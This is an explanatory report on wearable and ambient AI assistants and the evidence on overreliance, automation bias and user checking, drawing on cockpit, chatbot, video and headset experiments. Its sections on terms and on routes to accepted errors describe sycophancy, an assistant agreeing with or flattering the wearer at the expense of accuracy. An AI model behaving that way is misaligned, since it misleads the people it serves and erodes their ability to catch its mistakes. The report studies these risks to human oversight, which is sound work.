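# How always-present wearable and ambient AI changes user deference and oversight

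## What is always-present AI, and how could it change what people check?

Always-present AI is an AI assistant in a wearable or room-based device that is available, and often sensing its surroundings, for most of the day. The devices include glasses, pendants, wristbands, earpieces, smart speakers and talking toys. Most of the new ones run on a large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. The model is much the same as the one in a phone app, but people don't have to open an app to use it, and a pendant can pick up speech at breakfast, on the commute and in the office.

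Language models make mistakes, and their wrong answers are usually as fluent as their right ones, so it matters whether people notice. One concern about always-present AI is that people who have it with them all day will trust it more and check it less. Another is that an assistant with a lot of information about them will flatter them. Both concerns are plausible, but so far they are mostly extrapolations, because most of the strong experiments on how people take advice from AI used AI on a screen, and those results may not hold for wearables such as glasses.

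### From the microphone to the answer

Suppose a woman in a pharmacy picks up a box of cough medicine and asks the AI in her glasses whether she can take it with her usual tablets.

The glasses first have to capture the question, using microphones to pick up her voice and a camera to photograph the box. In their survey *AI Smart Glasses for Wearable Intelligence*, Yuan, Wang and colleagues (2026) report that most commercial models have 12- to 16-megapixel cameras and motion sensors that track head movement. Running all of this continuously would drain a very small battery, so some glasses use two chips. A low-power chip stays on and monitors sound for a wake word (a set phrase that starts the assistant), while the main processor sleeps until it is needed.

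Next, software turns the raw signals into something a language model can use. Speech recognition transcribes her question, and image analysis extracts the name and ingredients from the box. Either step can introduce mistakes before the model starts to answer. If the transcript has the wrong drug name, even a good model will answer the wrong question.

The language model then composes a reply. Current models need more computing power than a pair of glasses can hold, so, as Yuan and colleagues explain, the glasses do the simpler processing and send the more demanding reasoning to the cloud, meaning the company's or a partner's data centres. Before the model answers, the system may search a stored memory of earlier conversations, preferences and appointments, and add what it finds to the model's input. Without some such record, the model could not tell which tablets the user meant by "my usual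 tablets".

Finally, the reply can reach her as speech from a small loudspeaker near the ear, text on a display in the lens, a vibration that prompts her to look at her phone, or a note in an app that she reads in the evening. Of the twelve products that Yuan and colleagues tabulate, released between September 2023 and June 2026, six have no display. On those, she hears the answer once and can return to it only by taking out her phone.

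The woman in the pharmacy sees only the start and end of this process. If the answer is wrong, she can't easily tell whether the camera misread the label, the memory held last year's prescription, or the model made up a fact about the drug. She can still ask the pharmacist, but she has to think to.

### Summoned, recording, or unasked

Devices differ a lot in what starts this process. A *summoned* assistant does nothing visible until the wearer presses a button or speaks a wake word. Meta's pocket-sized Muse Charm mostly works this way. According to TechSpot's *Meta's Muse Charm is a $299 pocket AI gadget* (2026), a button on the side activates Muse, Meta's AI agent (an assistant that carries out tasks as well as answering questions). Muse can then set reminders, manage a calendar, take meeting notes or buy things, though Meta says purchases need the user's approval.

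Other devices *record passively*. They capture sound, images or other signals continuously or frequently, without a separate decision to record each time, which is called ambient capture. Amazon's Bee is about the purest example on the market. Siegler (2026), in *Bee Here Now*, describes a wearable with one button and no screen or loudspeaker. Its owner doesn't talk to it. It picks up the owner's conversations through the day, and an app shows summaries of them with suggested follow-ups. Siegler found that it soon identified his family members by name, though he had never entered their voices.

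The remaining mode is *proactive assistance*, in which the device offers help without being asked. On its product page for the Charm, Meta promises "timely suggestions" from an agent that learns its owner's preferences. Yuan and colleagues list proactive help among the field's open problems. They write that it may save effort but can also interrupt people, expose sensitive information, or act on a guess about what the wearer wants.

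Real products mix the modes. The Bee records passively and then proposes things to do, and the Charm waits for a button press but can also send an alert when a price drops. The distinction still matters because the mode affects how easily the wearer can catch a mistake. Someone who asks a question has it in mind and often has some idea of what a reasonable answer would look like. With passive recording, a mistake can sit in a summary until somebody reads it, perhaps weeks later, when nobody remembers the conversation well enough to object. With proactive help, people who are used to getting warnings may take the device's silence to mean that all is well. These are reasons to expect a difference between the modes, but they don't show how large it is.

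### The market up to December 2026

Early wearable devices were poorly received. When Google sold camera-equipped glasses in the early 2010s, cinemas and bars banned the people who wore them. Scientific American's *AI's next battleground is your body* recounts that episode and the failure of the start-up Humane. Humane's AI Pin, a screenless assistant that clipped to clothing and projected information onto the palm, performed badly, and one prominent reviewer called it the worst product he had ever reviewed. In early 2025 Humane closed and sold most of the company to Hewlett-Packard for $116 million. Friend, a start-up with a companion pendant, advertised in the New York subway, where people defaced its posters.

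Larger companies still bought makers of AI wearables. Amazon bought Bee in 2025, and that December Meta bought Limitless, which made a pendant with a conversational AI. By then, glasses had become the form people were willing to buy. Scientific American put total sales of Ray-Ban Meta glasses, made by Meta and the eyewear company EssilorLuxottica, at more than two million pairs.

In the second quarter of 2026, sales of these AI glasses almost doubled from a year earlier, according to Anzolin and Lo Nostro's July report for Reuters, *Ray-Ban maker EssilorLuxottica beats estimates as tariff refunds boost profit*. EssilorLuxottica's *Chiffre d'affaires T3* (2026) reported that revenue from wearables rose 20% in the third quarter at constant exchange rates. That figure includes Nuance Audio, the company's line of hearing devices, so it can't be compared directly with the near-doubling in spring.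 But *Ray-Ban maker's shares jump as strong eyewear sales temper AI glasses worries*, a Reuters report published by KSL in October, confirms that sales of the Ray-Ban Meta glasses slowed from the rates of earlier in the year. Reuters also expected a new competitor, Google's Gemini glasses, before the end of 2026.

Meta first showed the Charm at its developer conference in September 2026. It also said that Muse would come to its smart glasses (Fried, 2026, *Mark Zuckerberg predicts Muse will become a "personal superintelligence" for billions*). The Charm went on sale in the United States in early December for $299. It has its own mobile connection, so it needs no phone nearby after setup. Meta also announced Ray-Ban glasses without a camera, which *Meta's new $1,300 VR Glasses* (Horaczek, 2026) listed at $349 and on sale from 13 October.

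Accounts differ on why Meta removed the camera from its new glasses. The Straits Times' *Meta launches AI gadget Charm as race for post-smartphone hardware heats up* (2026) presents the glasses as an answer to privacy concerns. Techsponential's *Meta Connect 2026* (2026) suggests that Meta began the design well before the backlash against wearable cameras, to make the glasses lighter and cheaper. Both could be right, since Meta may have removed the camera to reduce weight and price, then used privacy to market the result. Either way, the glasses keep their microphones, which provide most of what a spoken assistant needs.

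Amazon relaunched the Bee in October at $75, and Siegler bought one at that price "almost on a whim". OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, has announced less than the others. In July its president said a "family of devices" was "coming soon" but gave no date, as Gangwar (2026) noted in *Not just one*. A week later, TechSpot's *OpenAI's mysterious ChatGPT device is a $300+ doughnut-shaped smart speaker* (2026) cited a Bloomberg report that the first device would be a portable speaker, due in 2027. Apple's lawsuit over trade secrets has since cast some doubt on the project. In October the judge said he was "highly likely" to grant Apple an injunction, and OpenAI offered not to use the disputed information while the case runs, according to AppleInsider's *OpenAI swears it won't use the Apple trade secrets* (2026). It is unclear how much an injunction would delay the speaker.

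Sales figures show how many people own a device, but an owner may hardly use its assistant. Techsponential's analyst, for example, uses Meta's camera glasses mostly to listen to podcasts.

### The terms, at a railway station

Research on this subject uses several words that everyday speech treats as near-synonyms. They can all be illustrated by a commuter who asks her earpiece which platform the 8:15 leaves from and hears "platform 4".

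*Trust* is a person's attitude that a system will serve them well under uncertainty, such as a commuter's belief that the earpiece is good with trains. *Reliance* is acting on the system's output, whatever one's attitude to it, which here means walking to platform 4. The two often go together, but not always. A late commuter may run to platform 4 despite doubting the earpiece, because she has no time to check. Another may trust it completely and still glance at the departure board out of habit. A questionnaire about trust therefore can't replace observing what people do.

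Now suppose the train leaves from platform 6. If she goes to platform 4, that is *overreliance*, which means accepting wrong output. Researchers usually measure it as the share of wrong advice that people follow. Following correct advice, which is the reason for having an assistant, does not count as overreliance.

*Automation bias* is the tendency to favour automated advice over other evidence, including one's own observation. For example, a traveller's earpiece directs her to platform 4, and she goes there despite passing a board showing platform 6. If the board is right, she has made a *commission error*, which means doing something wrong because the system advised it. An *omission error* is missing a problem because the system did not flag it. She would make one if her earpiece normally warned her of cancellations but didn't this time, and she waited for a train that the board listed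 as cancelled.

*Verification* means checking an output against another source before acting on it, such as a look at the board on the way in. *Oversight* is wider. It is a user's practical ability to notice, inspect, correct or stop what an AI says, records or does. The commuter has oversight if she can open the app and see that the earpiece took "8:15" for "8:50", correct it, and cancel the ticket it has just bought for the wrong train. She also has it if she can switch off the microphone when the passenger next to her starts a private phone call. (She is the *wearer* in that scene. The passenger is a *bystander*, as is anyone else the device can hear or see.)

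*Deference* is replacing one's own judgement with the AI's. Letting the earpiece decide whether she should go to the meeting is deference, but asking it for a platform number hardly counts, because she had no view about the platform to give up. *Sycophancy* is an AI's tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy or good advice. An example is the earpiece agreeing with her that ten minutes is plenty of time to get across town when the trip takes twenty-five.

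### Three routes to more accepted errors

Always-present AI could lead people to act on more wrong advice in three ways. People could get advice more often, because asking takes almost no effort and some devices offer advice without being asked. They could check each piece of advice less, because their hands are occupied or because earlier advice was right. The advice could also become more agreeable, because a system that stores months of someone's conversations has a lot of information about what they would like to hear.

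A simple formula keeps these apart:

accepted errors per day = n × e × (1 − c)

Here n is the number of pieces of advice a person receives in a day, e is the error rate (the share of that advice that is wrong), and c is the chance that the person catches an error before acting on it. The numbers below are invented to show how these quantities interact.

| Invented case | n | e | c | Accepted errors per day |
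|---|---|---|---|---|
| A chatbot on a phone, opened now and then | 10 | 5% | 50% | 0.25 |
| A worn device, with equally careful checking | 60 | 5% | 50% | 1.5 |
| A worn device, with less checking | 60 | 5% | 30% | 2.1 |

In the first case, the person acts on a wrong answer about once every four days. With the worn device, that rises to six times every four days, even though the model is just as accurate and the owner just as careful. The drop in checking then adds another 40%. On these numbers, the larger volume of answers causes more harm than the drop in checking, which is easy to overlook when the discussion is all about complacency.

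Sycophancy is harder to place because it affects two terms at once. It raises the error rate, e, because some flattering answers are false. If e rose from 5% to 7% in the last case, accepted errors would rise from 2.1 to about 2.9 a day. Sycophancy probably also lowers c, because people have less reason to check an answer that matches what they already believed.

The formula counts a wrong restaurant tip and a wrong drug dose as one error each. If the extra fifty questions are mostly trivial, a sixfold rise in errors may mean very little extra harm. The formula also treats e as fixed, though people might ask an always-present device easier or harder questions. It excludes omission errors because it counts only advice the device gives, not warnings it fails to give.

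It also doesn't show how people would have managed alone. Suppose (again inventing the number) that the wearer would get 10% of those sixty small decisions wrong without any device. That makes six mistakes a day, against 2.1 with the device, provided that she follows the good advice and corrects the errors she catches. Her total mistakes have gone down even though accepted errors have gone up. Whether a device does harm on balance therefore depends on how well people would do without it.

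### The whispering earring

A well-known story, older than any of these products, expresses the fear that even good advice could do damage. In "The Whispering Earring", which Scott Alexander (2012) told in *Clarity didn't work, trying mysterianism*, a topaz earring first whispers to its wearer, "Better for you if you take me off." If the wearer ignores this, the earring never repeats it. It then advises the wearer on every decision, and its advice is always better than what the wearer would have thought of alone. The advice starts with large choices and gradually extends to smaller ones, down to the movement of single muscles. The wearers lead prosperous lives and people love them. By the time they die, the parts of the brain that do the thinking have withered, while the parts that handle reflexes have grown.

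The usual moral of "The Whispering Earring" is that people should not hand over their agency, even to an adviser that means well and is right. The essay *Contra The Usual Interpretation Of "The Whispering Earring"* disputes this moral. It mentions a recent post by Dentosal, who reads the earring as a parable about handing one's planning and self-control to Claude, Anthropic's AI assistant, or to a successor.

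The story is useful here because it shows a possible harm that the formula doesn't measure. The earring is never wrong, so e is zero, and so is the number of accepted errors, however often it whispers and however little anyone checks. Any harm in the story is to the wearer's own ability to judge. Real assistants do make mistakes, and then the two problems can make each other worse, since a person who has stopped practising a judgement is less able to notice when the assistant is wrong. They are still separate claims, and an experiment that counts how much wrong advice people follow in an afternoon tests only the claim about errors.

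### The case for more checking

The opposite hypothesis is that people might check more things than before, because a device at hand makes checking easier. People often skip a check because it is a nuisance, such as when their phone is in a bag, a label is in small print, or the conversation took place days ago. For example, when a hotel charged Siegler for a drink at the bar that he had not ordered, the Bee's summary of his conversation with the bartender matched his own memory. For some people the gain is larger. Scientific American describes how glasses can caption conversations for people with impaired hearing and read signs and menus to people with impaired sight, who can then check a price they could not read before.

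In the formula, this claim means that c rises. It would have to rise a lot to offset the greater volume of advice. With sixty pieces of advice a day and a 5% error rate, the wearer must catch about 92% of the errors to match the occasional phone user's 0.25 uncaught errors a day.

The examples also show people checking the world with the help of an AI, which is different from checking the AI. When Siegler used the Bee against a hotel bill, he had a summary rather than a recording, and he considered such summaries "maybe not 100% accurate". His own memory was the independent source, and it happened to agree. If he had forgotten the evening, he would have had only the summary and no way to tell whether it was wrong. A wearer who doubts an answer and asks the same assistant whether it is sure also lacks an independent source. Smart glasses can provide one. A blind wearer can use them to reach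 a live helper through Be My Eyes, and a person who looks at the medicine box through the camera may well catch what the model misread.

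## When do people stop checking automated advice?

A pilot who doubts the flight computer can check the instruments, the kind of independent source that someone wearing a talking device often lacks. By the 1990s, airliners were so automated that psychologists began to ask whether pilots still checked them, and research on automation bias grew out of that question. The early experiments used desktop simulators, and the recent ones used chatbots on ordinary screens.

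### Students in a simulated cockpit

In an experiment for NASA, which Skitka describes in *Automation*, 80 undergraduates flew eight simulated flights on a computer, each lasting a little over eight minutes. They had to use a joystick constantly to keep a drifting circle centred, and press a button whenever a gauge went into the red or the aircraft passed a marker on a map.

Half the participants had an on-screen aid that announced these events and told them how to respond. Skitka told them that the aid could make mistakes but that the gauges and map were always right. The aid failed to announce six of the 100 events, and on another six occasions it gave an instruction that the gauges or the map contradicted.

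Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events (41%), compared with 0.18 (3%) for students without it. Commission errors were even more common than these omission errors. The aided students followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions, and nearly a quarter followed all six, although the correct reading was on the same screen.

Aviation Today's *safety in avionics blindly following the computer* (2000) said the disparity "should set off alarm bells" about cockpit design. But the aided students did better overall, giving about 89 correct responses out of 100, compared with 84 for unaided students. The aid prevented many ordinary lapses and introduced a smaller number of new mistakes.

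On average, the students underestimated the aid, guessing that it gave correct instructions 82% of the time when the actual figure was 94%. Those who agreed more strongly that the aid let them offload responsibility for the task tended to make more commission errors (a correlation of 0.66). Students who thought the aid made more mistakes tended to follow fewer wrong instructions, though the cause could run either way, since anyone who kept checking the gauges would have noticed more mistakes.

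In a second experiment, Skitka tested whether a partner would help by having 144 students fly alone or in pairs, with both members of a pair responsible for monitoring. The pairs made as many errors of both kinds as the students flying alone. A separate study also found the problem in two-person crews of professional pilots.

### Attention and the busy wearer

*Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010) reviewed the experiments on complacency and automation bias and explained both largely through attention. Complacency means monitoring an automated system less than one should. The review found that it occurs when people have several things to do at once and the manual tasks compete with the automated one for attention. On this account, a person who misses a failure may be busy with something else, rather than lazy or blindly trusting of the machine. Skitka's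 students, for example, had to attend to a circle that drifted away as soon as they neglected it, while the aid seemed to be monitoring the gauges for them.

*Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) applies similar reasoning to language models. People have limited time and mental capacity, so when a task demands more than they can process, they may accept the model's output without verifying it. A deadline makes this worse because it leaves less time to check the advice before acting on it.

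Reliability also discourages checking. Someone who checks everything finds a mistake about once in 17 checks if an aid is wrong 6% of the time, but only once in 100 if it is wrong 1% of the time. Each check takes the same effort but is less likely to catch a mistake, so people are likely to check less often.

A more reliable aid can let fewer errors through even if its users check it less. Suppose (with invented numbers) that the error rate falls from 6% to 1%, and that the user's chance of catching an error falls from 50% to zero. Accepted errors still drop from three per hundred pieces of advice to one. But the user has stopped looking for the remaining error, which could matter a lot if she has also begun to trust the aid with more serious questions.

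A commuter hurrying through a station with an earpiece resembles the student with the joystick. She has to avoid other people, watch the stairs and perhaps keep up a conversation, all of which are more urgent than looking at the departure board. She is worse placed to check than the students, who had the gauges in view and knew that monitoring them was part of the job. She may have to stop and take out her phone to check a spoken answer. But she usually asked the question herself, and she doesn't have to deal with a hundred events in just over an hour.

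Satellite navigation is an older case of people following automated guidance on the move. In 2012, three Japanese students on holiday in Queensland tried to drive to North Stradbroke Island because their navigation device showed a route across Moreton Bay. Their hired car got stuck in the mud at low tide, and the water rose around it. This was a commission error in Skitka's sense, because they followed the device despite contrary evidence they could see through the windscreen.

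Such accidents show that people can keep following automated advice despite very strong evidence that it is wrong, but they are weak evidence of how common this is. Newspapers report on the drivers who end up in the water, not the many who see it and turn round. Navigation errors are also easier to notice than errors in most spoken advice, because a wrong turn often becomes obvious within minutes, whereas someone given a wrong answer about a medicine may never find out.

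### A chatbot that was wrong half the time

The fullest test of how people treat wrong answers from a chatbot is *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, January 2026). Shaw and Nave preregistered three experiments, filing their hypotheses before they analysed the data. The experiments covered 1,372 participants and 9,593 trials in total.

Participants in this study used a chatbot, running OpenAI's GPT-4o, inside a survey page. Those in the laboratory sat in private cubicles at standard computers, and those online had to use a desktop or laptop. Some news sites wrongly described it as a study of wearables.

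Participants answered seven questions from an adapted Cognitive Reflection Test, a set of puzzles in which the first answer that comes to mind is wrong. In the best-known puzzle of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Most people immediately think the ball costs ten cents, but it costs five. Participants could consult the chatbot or ignore it. Hidden instructions made it give either the correct answer or the tempting wrong one, at random, with a short explanation.

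In the first experiment, 121 people worked alone and 238 had the chatbot. People with the chatbot consulted it on slightly more than half the questions. When they did, they followed correct advice 93% of the time and faulty advice 80%. People working alone got 45.8% of the questions right. With the chatbot available, accuracy was 71.0% when its advice was correct and 31.5% when its advice was faulty. Average confidence was 77% with the chatbot and 65% without it, and was not noticeably lower among people who happened to get more faulty answers.

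The 80% figure probably overstates the chatbot's influence. Its wrong answers were the ones people tend to think of unaided, and participants working alone got more than half the questions wrong, so someone who followed the chatbot to a wrong answer might have reached it anyway. The fall in accuracy from 45.8% to 31.5% is a better measure of the harm, though it also includes questions where people never opened the chat.

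In the second experiment, with 485 people, some had only 30 seconds per question. In the third, with 450, some earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each correct answer and learned immediately whether each answer was right. The table shows the percentage of correct answers. For the second and third experiments, the chatbot columns cover people who used the chatbot at least twice, and the "no AI" column comes from one question each participant answered without it.

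| Condition | No AI | Correct AI | Faulty AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment, everyone with access | 45.8 | 71.0 | 31.5 |
| Second, no time limit | 46.9 | 80.0 | 20.4 |
| Second, 30-second limit | 32.6 | 71.3 | 12.1 |
| Third, no payment or feedback | 42.4 | 77.2 | 26.8 |
| Third, payment and feedback | 64.2 | 84.8 | 40.6 |

Time pressure lowered accuracy throughout, but it did not make people open the chatbot or follow its faulty advice more often. They followed that advice 75% of the time without a time limit and 72% with one. People who rejected the faulty advice did worse under time pressure. They usually failed to find the right answer, perhaps partly because Shaw and Nave counted unanswered questions as wrong. If hurried wearers behave similarly, they may doubt an answer but lack the time to find a better one.

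Payment and feedback helped more, raising the rate at which people rejected faulty advice from 20% to 42%. Users' accuracy was still 44 percentage points lower when the chatbot was faulty than when it was correct. Shaw and Nave combined the two measures, so how much each contributed is unknown. This matters because people outside the laboratory often care about getting an answer right but seldom get immediate feedback.

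### When deferring makes sense

Shaw and Nave call the uncritical adoption of AI answers "cognitive surrender". They add that it isn't inherently irrational, since a person may do well to defer to a system that is statistically better. Their own figures show how low the bar can be. If the chatbot is right in a share *p* of cases, then

expected accuracy with the chatbot = 71.0*p* + 31.5(1 − *p*)

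The formula gives 45.8%, the average score of people working alone, when the chatbot's accuracy *p* is about 0.36. A chatbot that was right on only four questions in ten would therefore have raised the average score. At the 50% accuracy used in the experiment, the formula gives about 51%, so people did better on these puzzles with access to a chatbot that was wrong half the time.

The calculation assumes that people would use a worse chatbot in the same way, and it counts every mistake equally. It also depends on the puzzles being hard, because someone who gets 90% right alone has much more to lose from bad advice. It is still a useful reminder that following wrong advice does not prove people should have ignored the adviser. In Wharton Executive Education's *Thinking Fast, Slow, Artificially* (2026), Nave sets the higher standard of an AI that helps when it is right and "doesn't harm you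 when it's wrong". Users can reasonably judge an adviser by its average, but they could do better still by telling its good answers from its bad ones, which most participants did poorly.

### Fewer people say "I don't know"

People who doubt an answer can also decline to give one. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five online experiments on this choice, with 3,132 people. The researchers asked participants six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*, and participants could always decline to answer. Some could also consult an AI model, Step 3.5 Flash. The researchers had chosen the model and the questions so that its advice would nearly always be wrong.

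When people weren't paid for accuracy, they answered 27% of the questions correctly on their own and 9% with the AI. The share of "I don't know" responses also fell, most sharply in the second experiment, from 44% to 3%. The widely reported rise in confidence, from 30 to 76 on a 100-point scale, comes from the only experiment that measured it. The Next Web's *AI advice made people three times less accurate but twice as confident* presents all these figures together, which makes them look like the results of a single test.

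The choice of questions caused most of the fall in accuracy. If advice is almost always wrong, anyone who follows it will score badly, so the result mainly shows that people followed it. Marcoccia and colleagues tried some newer models on the same six questions. All of them got the hardest one wrong but were often right on the others. With one of those models, participants' accuracy might well have gone up. The researchers acknowledge that they were not trying to estimate how accurate AI assistants are in general.

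The disappearance of "I don't know" answers is harder to attribute to the questions, because participants had no obvious way to tell that the AI was bad at this kind of film trivia. Answering may still have been a sensible response to a mistaken belief about the AI's ability. Wrong answers carried no penalty in the unpaid experiments, so participants had no reason to hold back a suggestion that might be right.

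Other participants gained ten cents for a correct answer, lost ten for a wrong one and got nothing for declining, so it made sense to answer if they were more than 50% sure. In the experiment that measured confidence, people with both the AI and the payments reported an average of 73.5 out of 100. If that were their probability of being right, they would earn an average of nearly five cents a question by answering. But they were right only 17% of the time and lost about six cents a question, while people without the AI lost about one. They were wrong to believe the AI, but answering was reasonable given that belief.

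With payments and a reminder beside every question, people consulted the AI less, 4.5 times out of six instead of 5.3. They also declined to answer somewhat more often, but they still said "I don't know" much less often than people without the AI (8% against 41%).

The last experiment is the most relevant to proactive assistance because the AI's answer appeared automatically. Without payment, "I don't know" fell from 35% of responses to 1%, and correct answers fell from 27% to 7%. Marcoccia and colleagues found similar results in the previous experiment, where people had to request the advice. The two experiments recruited separate groups, so the comparison is rough, but it gives no sign that people discounted advice because they hadn't asked for it. A wearable device that gives unrequested answers could have a similar effect, although interrupting someone in the street is different from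 adding a line to a survey page.

### Who goes back to the source

None of these chatbot studies recorded whether people looked anything up elsewhere. In *Overreliance on AI in Information-seeking from Video Content*, Møller, Pierri and colleagues (2026) could see when people checked, because the source videos were on the same page. They gave 917 participants three rounds of questions about short news and history clips. Some participants had only the videos, while others also had an AI assistant that had processed them. For part of the group with the assistant, it gave good answers for two rounds and then began giving plausible false ones in the third.

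Among people who didn't watch the relevant part of the video, those with the helpful assistant were 27 to 35 percentage points more accurate than those with no AI. Those who relied on the deceptive assistant, which gave false answers, got only about 20% right, 29 to 32 points below those with no AI. People who had watched the relevant part lost only 5 to 9 points when they relied on the deceptive assistant.

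So most of the damage came from people who didn't look at the evidence, and few people saw it and still sided with the AI. This fits Parasuraman and Manzey's emphasis on attention better than it fits the idea that people distrust what they see. The result is not conclusive, because participants chose whether to watch, and those who did may already have been more careful.

People's confidence stayed at around 4.5 out of 5 whether they had no AI, a helpful one or a deceptive one, so it didn't show who had been misled. Checking also declined quickly. Between the first round and the third, the share of questions that people answered by asking the AI, without watching the relevant clip, rose by 15 percentage points for short videos and 17 for long ones. The session was meant to take only about 20 minutes, whereas people may wear a device for months.

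Some people did become suspicious. For short videos, participants asked the AI and then watched the relevant clip for 7.9% of answers with the helpful assistant and 15.7% with the deceptive one. For long videos, the rise was smaller, from 9.9% to 13.8%. The source was one click away, so it was easier to check than it would be for most questions people ask aloud.

These low rates contrast with what people say about themselves. In Pyae's (2026) survey of 153 people, *Verification Without Distrust*, most respondents used chatbots daily, and 67% agreed that they double-check a chatbot's information before acting on it. Different stakes may explain part of the gap. People have little reason to verify answers in a paid quiz about the Olympics, whereas Pyae's respondents, mostly students in technical fields, may have been thinking of coursework. People also tend to overstate their good habits.

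In the survey's main result, Pyae found no detectable association between how much people trusted chatbots and how much they checked them (a correlation of 0.01, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.15 to 0.17), although one would expect people with more trust to check less. The survey measured trust and checking with one question each, which makes a weak relationship easy to miss. When Pyae removed five people who had given the same response to every item, the correlation became −0.12, still too small to distinguish from zero in a sample of that size.

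In Shaw and Nave's experiments, people who reported more trust in AI consulted the chatbot more and followed more of its wrong answers. However, according to a slide presentation from the National Academies, the correlation between trust in automation and dependence on it is positive but often low. So a wearer's growing trust in her device is weak evidence that she has stopped checking it, and sceptical wearers may stop checking too.

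### After a month of help

All these experiments lasted one session, so they can't show whether people lose the ability to check. MIT News' *The consequences of relying on AI for accurate news* describes a longer study, in which researchers at the MIT Media Lab followed 67 people for four weeks as they judged whether news items were real. Each item paired a headline with an image. Participants were 21% more accurate with a chatbot's help. But by the fourth week, their performance on new items without help had fallen 15 percentage points below where it started. About a quarter of them felt they were improving.

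This is some evidence for the fear in the story of the whispering earring. MIT News compares the decline to GPS's effect on people's sense of direction.

The study is small, though, and used only about 50 news items. The article mentions no comparison group that judged news for a month without AI, so it is hard to tell whether people lost skill, got bored, or faced harder items in the final week. The chatbot's style also seemed to matter, as people who had to answer guiding questions kept more of their ability than people who got direct answers. A month of typed conversations about headlines is also limited evidence for predicting the effects of years of spoken advice on all kinds of subjects.

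### Alerts that people ignore

People can also rely on a device too little. The National Academies slides contrast complacency with the "cry wolf" effect, in which people trust automation less than they should and ignore it or turn it off. This may be a more likely failure than complacency when a device interrupts its wearer with warnings.

False alarms can outnumber real ones even when a device is fairly accurate, because real problems are rare. In an invented example, a pair of glasses assesses 1,000 everyday situations, ten of which contain something the wearer needs to know. The glasses detect nine of the ten and raise a false alarm in 5% of the other 990, or about 50 times. The wearer then gets about 59 alerts, of which about 15% are real. If she learns to dismiss them, she will follow very little bad advice, but she will also miss most of the nine real warnings.

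The manufacturer could set a higher confidence threshold for alerts. If the glasses then detected seven of the ten problems and raised a false alarm in 1% of the other cases, the wearer would get about 17 alerts, roughly 40% of them real. She would have much better reason to listen. But the glasses would now miss three problems instead of one, and a wearer who had come to rely on the alerts would probably miss them too, as Skitka's students missed the events that their aid failed to flag.

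## What happens when the advice comes from a device on the body?

Very few experiments have given people AI advice through something they were wearing. The closest ones used a headset, a smartwatch and bone-conduction headphones, which send sound through the skull and leave the ears open. All took place in single sessions under controlled conditions, so they are evidence about worn devices but not about devices people wear all day.

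### Three wrong steps at the juice mixer

The most direct test comes from a master's thesis from Vienna, *Investigating Trust in AI and Overreliance on AI-Generated Guidance* (Rejc, 2026). Eighteen people mixed coloured water on a laboratory rig that imitates an industrial machine, with pumps, sensors and six vessels. They wore Microsoft's HoloLens 2, an augmented-reality headset that adds text and graphics to the wearer's view of the real world. The headset showed them an instruction manual, markers around parts of the machine, and a chat window for an assistant that ran on a language model. They asked the assistant questions aloud, and it answered in text and speech.

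Each participant did three tasks. The assistant gave wrong instructions on three of the 16 steps in the first task and made no mistakes in the other two. Rejc designed the wrong instructions to sound plausible and told nobody about them until the end. The manual was correct throughout, and the matching page appeared next to the chat window when the assistant answered. Participants could catch a mistake by comparing the answer with that page or by looking carefully at the machine.

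Eleven of the 18 people (61%) followed at least one wrong instruction, and four followed all three. On average, people followed 1.17 of the three, an overreliance rate of 39%. Eight followed the first wrong instruction and six followed the last, so a few may have become warier. Because the sample was small, the share who would follow at least one wrong instruction in a larger group of similar people could plausibly be anywhere from about 40% to 80%.

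The 39% is about half the rate at which Shaw and Nave's participants followed faulty answers from a chatbot on an ordinary screen, but the tasks differed, so the gap doesn't mean headsets make people more careful. Shaw and Nave used puzzles whose wrong answers are tempting, while Rejc's participants had the right instructions next to the wrong ones. Rejc also didn't give any group the same faulty instructions on a phone or on paper, so we can't tell from the thesis whether the headset made any difference.

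### Looking at the manual and missing the mistake

Rejc divided the participants into those who followed at least one wrong instruction and those who followed none. The table gives the average for each group.

| | Followed a wrong instruction (11 people) | Followed none (7 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Trust before the tasks (1 to 5) | 3.14 | 2.98 |
| Trust after the first task | 2.92 | 2.17 |
| Time looking at the manual, first task | 5 min 33 s | 4 min 49 s |
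| Time looking at the chat, first task | 6 min 5 s | 4 min 51 s |
| Steps done correctly, first task | 69% | 94% |
| Steps done correctly, second task | 89% | 96% |
| Steps done correctly, third task | 77% | 88% |

People who trusted the assistant more followed more of its wrong instructions (a rank correlation of 0.59). Rejc concludes that trusting users may be more vulnerable to an assistant's mistakes. But participants reported this trust after the first task, when they had already followed or rejected the wrong instructions. Before the tasks, people who went on to follow wrong instructions trusted the assistant about as much as people who followed none. Afterwards, trust had fallen by 0.8 points among those who followed none and by only 0.2 among the others. So it is at least as likely that noticing the mistakes lowered people's trust as that high trust stopped them noticing. Rejc makes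 this point too. With a sample this small, the difference between the two falls in trust could also be due to chance.

Differences in how careful people were could also explain part of the correlation. The people who followed wrong instructions got about five of the 16 steps wrong in the first task, and the assistant had misled them on only about two of those. Following the wrong instructions may have caused some of the other errors. But this group also did worse on the later tasks, when the assistant was always right, which suggests they were less careful or found the machine harder to use.

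The eye-tracking results are mixed. Across the three tasks, people with more trust spent less time looking at the manual (a correlation of −0.33) and more time looking at the chat (0.29), which Rejc interprets as less verification. Yet the time people spent on the manual was almost unrelated to how many wrong instructions they followed (−0.10), and the group that made these errors looked at it slightly longer on average. In the video experiment by Møller and colleagues, people who had watched the relevant clip were much harder to deceive, but looking at the right page of the manual gave people at the juice mixer no such protection. Someone may look at a manual to find the next step, or because they are lost, without comparing it with what the assistant said. Rejc also counted it as overreliance when people compared the two and still followed the assistant.

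An earlier experiment on the same rig, which Rejc also analyses, shows how much an assistant can displace other sources. All 36 participants wore the headset and had the manual, but only half had the assistant, which was highly accurate this time. In the first task, people with the assistant looked at the manual for about two and a half minutes, compared with almost five minutes for those without it. The two groups reported nearly the same mental workload. Reading less of the manual did no obvious harm here, because the assistant's answers came from the same manual, but people with the assistant would have had less chance of spotting a mistake if there had been one.

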